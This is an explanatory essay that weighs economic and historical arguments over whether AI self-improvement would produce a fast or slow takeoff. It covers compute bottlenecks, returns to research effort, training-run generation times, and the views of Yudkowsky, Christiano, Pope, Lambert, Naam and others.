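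Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (a different quantity from the σ in the breeder's equation). It measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative price changes. Let *K* be computing, *L* research labour and *F* the resulting research effort. If both count equally, a standard formula is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

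When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the *L* term approaches zero and *F* approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited researchers could then speed up progress by a factor of only about 5 if σ is 0.7, or about 30 if σ is 0.83. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an Epoch AI post that used 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing. Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory. Manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research might multiply labour by many thousands. These estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress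 would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Forethought also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than computing itself, and that experiments need less computing as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips.

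Sceptics can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that these won't become more plentiful because a method that makes experiments more efficient also makes the largest training run more efficient, so the ratio between them stays the same. Forethought answers that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which has reduced the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run.

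This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't the only thing that matters, but weaker evidence that they don't matter much. The number of researchers and the total amount of computing both grew rapidly over the same period, and either could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, later tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the fact that computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing per employee. In symbols,

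ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of computing)

The estimate was 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. On this estimate, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing without limit.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing with the number of near-frontier experiments, *E*:

*E* = *x* × (research computing / computing for training frontier models)

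The factor *x* measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative as a full-size run, *x* is 1,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than the price of computing fell. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

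So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need computing or near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The data are also poor, because the headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year. This assumption fixes the ratio in the formula for *E*, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies could run their own trials, giving some teams more researchers and others more chips.

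More researchers and better researchers may not be interchangeable either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that measure all research labour in one unit, because they imply that enough first-year students could outdo a leading AI researcher. He instead divides research into tasks and supposes that AI can do a share *a* of them. If people have to do the rest, unlimited AI labour can multiply research by at most

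1 / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks could speed up research at most about sixfold, however many copies work on it. A larger speedup would require AI that can do more of the tasks. His model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments could lower the limit.

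In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best human expert, which is some direct evidence that better judgement saves computing. But nobody has published a similar comparison near the frontier, where a saving of that size would be worth far more.

### Do small tests predict large results?

The number of useful tests a company can afford depends heavily on *x*, how well small experiments predict large ones. Suppose a company tries a change in three training runs that use a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of a frontier run's computing. If the change saves 2%, 4% and 6% of the computing in these runs, it would save about 10% at full size if the trend continued. At GPT-4.5's scale, the three runs would together cost about $4 million, so a budget of $4.5 billion would pay for about 1,100 such tests, compared with 12 full runs. If the two smaller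 runs were enough, the same budget would pay for about 11,000 tests.

The trend doesn't always continue at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that new methods have reduced the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. Over five years, that would be a factor of about 8 for small models and nearly 100 for frontier models. Some of the most valuable changes must then have looked unimpressive in small tests, and an AI that kept only the winners of those tests would have discarded them.

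But Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, as fast as Gundlach and colleagues' figure for frontier models. The two estimates may measure different things, but together they leave it unclear how much faster progress is at large scale.

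Understanding why a method works would help an AI most in predicting whether a change that helps a small model will also help one a thousand times as large. Without that understanding, the AI would need a series of increasingly large runs to find out. A reliable theory of how the benefit of one kind of change depends on model size would replace many large tests, even if it didn't explain everything the weights compute.

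### Would an AI arrive with hardware to spare?

Long before these estimates existed, people argued on LessWrong about whether hardware would limit takeoff. One writer was fairly sure that takeoff would require repeatedly doubling and quadrupling the hardware, not just rewriting software. Another replied that this was hard to reconcile with the belief that AI was a long way off, because AI could plausibly arrive soon if hardware was the main obstacle. If the obstacle was software, computers would keep improving while people searched for the right program. The first AI could then run fast or in many copies, or there would be a lot of room to make its software more efficient.

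The first writer answered that he expected AI to need special brain-like hardware, with artificial neurons that formed physical connections as they learned. Someone would have to build a huge number of these neurons, and finding the program that wired them up might take decades. This answers the objection, because progress in ordinary computers wouldn't supply the neurons. But AI developers ended up simulating neural networks on mass-produced chips.

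The second writer's argument has turned out half right. The writer overlooked the possibility that the search for better software would itself use up the hardware. AI developers found methods that kept improving with more computing, so they bought chips as fast as they could. This left no large stock of idle chips for a better program to use, and a frontier training run still takes months. But the chips that train a model can run tens of thousands of copies of it, so AI systems that do research have had plenty of hardware to run on from the start.

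Compute multipliers like Anthropic's could also create spare capacity for training. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, then two years from now an AI could test six variants for the price of testing one today, even if chips got no cheaper. But so far, developers have mostly used such savings to train larger models.

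## Does the argument point to a slow or a fast takeoff?

One of the argument's premises concerns self-understanding, which affects the gain per trial (how much a typical tested change improves the system). Another concerns spare capacity, which limits the number of trials per month. The argument leaves out the generation time, which determines how soon an improved system can start looking for the next improvement.

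If the gain per trial and the number of trials are both low, takeoff starts slowly. But a self-improving AI changes both quantities, so takeoff could still become fast later. That depends on whether the AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### Will each doubling take longer than the last?

Economists describe that race with a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Eth and Davidson use it in a simple model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work those chips can do, and *R* cumulative research effort.

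1. By the definition of *r*, *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*. To double *S*, the AI has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

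Take an *r* of 1.5 and a first doubling of six months. Each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds

6 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 29 months

In the model, software efficiency becomes infinite after 29 months. Nobody expects that to happen, because *r* would fall as software approached its physical limits, but the model could still be roughly right for many doublings before then. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing down.

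| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 20 months | 26 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 15 months | 16 months |

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that runaway self-improvement is not inevitable, because each improvement will probably take more effort than the last. Effort probably will rise, but that alone isn't enough to stop a runaway. With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more research than the one before. Progress slows only if the research needed more than doubles each time.

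The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that the doubling time could fall to a month or two once huge numbers of AI researchers are at work. With a first doubling of one month and an *r* of 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency rises 32-fold in ten months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. So a takeoff can be fast even with an *r* below 1. If "fast" means days to months, a takeoff can also be slow with an *r* above 1, as in the example with an *r* of 1.5 and a first doubling of six months.

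Suppose an AI that understands itself poorly gets only a tenth as much out of its research as one that understands itself well. In the model, every doubling then takes ten times as long, and the 29 months become 24 years. But *r* is still 1.5, so each doubling is still shorter than the last. A constant handicap can therefore delay a takeoff a great deal, but it can't stop the process from speeding up.

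The argument points to a slow takeoff only if the handicap of not understanding itself grows as the system improves. This could happen if the simple changes ran out and the remaining ones worked only in combination, since the number of blind attempts needed rises steeply with the number of parts that have to change together. But the system's self-understanding might also improve, which would shrink the handicap. The argument gives no reason to expect the handicap to grow.

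### How large is *r*?

One can estimate *r* from past research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, though neither is easy to measure.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles. The estimates for training image-recognition systems ranged from 9 to 16 months. Those for language translation were four to six months, and the one for the video game Dota was only 25 days, though those studies were rougher and covered shorter periods. Epoch AI estimated eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given ability has halved even faster, about every 3.6 months since November 2021, but part of that came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson's figure of six months is a compromise between these last two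 estimates.

Later estimates are no closer together. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of a 3.5-fold gain per year (doubling every 6.6 months) for the whole process of making a model, and another of a tenfold gain per year (doubling every 3.6 months).

Estimates of *r* itself vary at least as much:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
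| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard form | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI's figure for image recognition is probably the most relevant. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and at 2.4 it takes a third less time. The figure for algorithms in general is the weakest. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

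Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates of *r* upwards. They think that better fine-tuning and scaffolds, which most of these studies leave out, could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that entirely new abilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

That guess may be too high, because AI researchers had more and more chips over the same period. If the extra experiments those chips allowed produced part of the progress, counting only researchers overstates their contribution. Cunningham and colleagues include both researchers and chips, and estimate that each roughly tripled every year. They estimate that efficiency in the main stage of training also roughly tripled every year, based on the Epoch AI study that put its doubling time at about eight months. These estimates give an *r* of about 1, which is on the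 boundary. The result also depends on the choice of data. If they had used the estimate of tenfold progress instead of threefold, *r* would have been about 2.1.

So the published figures don't settle whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down on its own.

### Growth that has to wait for training runs

The doubling model treats improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery made the AI researchers slightly better at once. In reality, an AI has to finish an improved version before that version can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what difference this makes. Let *A*ₙ be the system's ability after *n* rounds of improvement, *f* the gain from a round, and *T*ₙ the generation time of round *n*:

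*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

time needed for *n* rounds = *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ

If there is a shortest possible generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite too, however large the gains are. Growth becomes singular, meaning that ability reaches infinity at a definite date, only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and the gains add up without limit.

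Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems design the chips they run on and each new generation makes them twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if generation times shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one, and so on, their sum has no upper limit and growth never becomes infinite in a finite time.

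To see how much months-long training runs matter, take the example with an *r* of 1.5 again, but let the AI researchers improve only when a four-month training run ends. They do the same kind of research as before, at a pace set by the latest finished model:

| Time since the start | Gain in efficiency, continuous model | Gain in efficiency, new model every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5-fold | 3-fold |
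| 24 months | 190-fold | 21-fold |
| 28 months | 19,000-fold | 49-fold |
| 40 months | (infinite after 29 months) | 3,100-fold |

The two versions start out much alike and then diverge sharply. With four-month rounds there is no explosion at 29 months, but growth keeps getting faster and still produces a 3,100-fold gain in less than three and a half years. A long generation time rules out a takeoff in days and, in this example, one in months.

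An AI could use better algorithms to shorten its training runs instead of training larger models. Eth and Davidson point out that after training efficiency doubles twice, a four-month run for a model of the same ability takes one month. Ord expects the time per generation to reach a minimum eventually. Changing a scaffold takes far less time than a training run, but he doubts that such changes would improve the system much while the model inside stays the same. This fits the experiments with frozen models, in which improvement levelled off.

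Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at a steady percentage rate set by human researchers. The rate would then climb as AI took over the work and rounds got shorter. Once rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would continue at a much higher steady rate until the technology reached some limit. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen in a year.

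### A threshold or a gradual speed-up?

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to have a sharp threshold. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. While each split caused slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction died away. When that average reached 1.0006, the radiation doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that a system that feeds its output back into itself will usually either die out or grow explosively, and that only a very particular law of diminishing returns would keep it between the two.

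In the doubling model, an *r* of 1 is the same kind of threshold, but crossing it doesn't by itself make takeoff fast. If *r* is 1.05 and the first doubling takes six months, the explosion takes 15 years.

Fermi's reactor also shows how much the generation time matters. Less than 1% of the neutrons come out seconds after the split instead of immediately. At 1.0006 the reaction couldn't grow without these late neutrons, so it had to wait for them. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the radiation would have doubled within seconds. The reactor would have been over the threshold in either case, but the delay gave its operators time to push in a control rod.

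For a fast takeoff, AI would have to go well past the threshold in one jump. That could happen if AI research required several abilities at once and an AI that lacked one of them was almost useless. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that this is unlikely. In his view, before anyone builds an AI that can do all of AI research, people will be using one that does it somewhat worse or needs help with parts of it. Research will speed up while people are still doing much of the work, so progress will already be fast when full automation arrives.

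So far, events fit Christiano's view better. Current systems can't set a research agenda, but companies use them for a large share of the work because people supply the missing abilities. Eth and Davidson describe how this could continue once AI can do 95% of research tasks. People could then spend all their time on the other 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before.

A takeoff that begins gradually can still end quickly. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree that *r* is well above 1 and still disagree about how much warning there will be. On Christiano's view, the years before full automation would already look very unusual, and developers would have several generations of nearly as capable systems to learn from.

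### What the evolution of humans suggests

The main historical evidence for a jump is the human species. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages separated six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms. Yet humans have landed on the moon, while chimpanzees have developed nothing close to the technology required. Yudkowsky infers that modest improvements to a mind can bring enormous gains in ability, and that the returns to such improvements did not diminish much as human intelligence evolved.

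Evolution is relevant to the argument from self-understanding because it works by blind variation and selection. If it produced human intelligence from that of apes, a process without self-understanding can produce a very large jump in ability. This took millions of years, but each generation lasted two or three decades. An AI that tests a variant in hours could go through as many generations much sooner.

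Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, offered a different explanation in a 2023 post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Most animals learn a good deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die because genes don't record it. Human ancestors became good enough at teaching and imitating one another that each generation could start roughly where the last one stopped. On this account, a small change in brains had a huge effect because it let knowledge build up across generations.

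The timing supports Pope. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and nearly all of modern technology is a few centuries old. Knowledge grew over that period, but brains did not get noticeably better.

If culture explains the jump, AI may have no similar jump ahead of it. Language models already learn from an enormous amount of accumulated human writing, and developers can copy a trained model's weights exactly. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a simple change that greatly improved that ability could go unused for a long time. AI developers constantly test for useful abilities, so they would probably find such a change early.

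Pope gives a good reason not to expect a jump in AI just because humans had one, but he doesn't show that AI has no similar waste left to remove. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so whatever one copy works out on a job is mostly lost to the others unless someone saves it. An AI whose copies kept learning and pooled what they learned would end this waste, much as culture did for humans. Cunningham and colleagues mention efficient learning during use as one discovery that could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

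The brain also provides evidence of how much software could improve. Eth and Davidson use a common estimate that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain has done about 10²⁴ operations by working age. When they wrote in 2025, developers were using close to 10²⁶ operations to train the largest models. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, training could become at least a hundred times as efficient, which is between six and seven doublings. With an *r* of 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, those doublings would take about 23 months. Training might also become more efficient than the brain, so this comparison shows only that software improvements won't run out immediately.

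### Losses in the loop

Lambert thinks that AI will keep improving itself but that each round of improvement will lose something. In *Lossy self-improvement* he argues that a runaway requires AI to keep building better AI without outside help, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and friction not to build up.

Lambert doubts all three. Agents are good at lowering a single number such as the loss, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also doubts that large numbers of agents can work well together. A researcher can easily direct three or four agents, but few can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into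 the same problem.

He also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The argument from self-understanding depends on a growing handicap of this kind. But Lambert's evidence for it is mostly experience with human organisations, plus a decline in patents per person since the 19th century. AI agents can read one another's logs in full, and they have made good use of this in small experiments. It is not yet known whether ten thousand of them could do so on one large project.

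Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a similar worry in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. Early results look impressive, but progress slows because the remaining apples are out of reach. They call this pattern a "growth spurt". For example, if a kernel already uses chips at 50% efficiency, even a perfect AI can only double the kernel's speed.

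Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. This is hard to test without specifying how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen along a roughly straight line. Ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. General measures of AI ability have the same problem, so someone who expects linear progress on one scale may not disagree with someone who expects exponential progress on another.

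### How much stronger would the loop have to be?

In a September 2026 essay, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and superhuman AI in fields where a program can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. But he thinks runaway self-improvement would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

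Part of Naam's evidence is a difference between benchmarks and real research. Based on benchmark scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. In OpenAI's own research, its models reached 80% without human help only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the tasks are not the same. A researcher may also step in because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so an intervention doesn't always mean that the agent would have failed.

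Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from its parts. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human researchers. That requires

*r* × (rise in research effort per point of AI ability) × (points of ability gained from efficiency) > 1

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third term is about 6.5, or roughly 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. With an *r* of 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

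The actual figure seems to be lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If Claude gave them no help at the start of that period, the gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so the loop would need to be 1.8 times as strong for the product to reach 1.

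Much depends on the engineers' report, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting those numbers into the same formula gives a product of only 0.14 to 0.28, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself, which overlaps with Naam's range. A large part of the disagreement over how close AI is to sustaining its own progress may therefore depend on how much one trusts people's estimates of their own productivity.

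The gain per point also seems to be rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent jump. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

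Besides the software loop, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots produce more of them. Even without robots, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. These loops are slower because factories and power stations take years to build, and local opposition can stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition. But a software loop too weak to sustain itself on its own could still keep going with help from the other loops.

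### Where each position parts from the argument

Yudkowsky accepts something close to the argument's second step, that without self-understanding a system can improve only by selection. In a 2007 definition that Lambert quotes, he says true recursive self-improvement appears only after an AI has gained significant understanding of itself. He rejects the first step, since a seed AI would be built to understand itself.

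Christiano's position conflicts with the second step. AI systems that help people with research are already improving AI, using guided variation and those people's knowledge, long before any of the systems could work alone. Pope's position also conflicts with it, because training stores what a model learns in its weights, whereas in evolution most of what each animal learns is lost when it dies.

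Eth and Davidson accept the fourth step, that capacity is scarce, and even assume that the number of chips is fixed. They deny the last step, that a slow takeoff follows, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Ord's result also counts against the last step. Scarce capacity limits how many variants an AI can test at once, but how fast growth can become depends on how short a round of improvement can get.

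Lambert and Naam agree that takeoff will be slow, but neither relies on the argument's first two steps. Lambert's reasons are friction and narrow measures of success, which would remain even if an AI understood itself perfectly. Naam thinks the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues object only to treating the conclusion as certain, because scarce capacity and poor self-understanding make takeoff slow only if they keep the loop below the threshold, and the loop is getting stronger.
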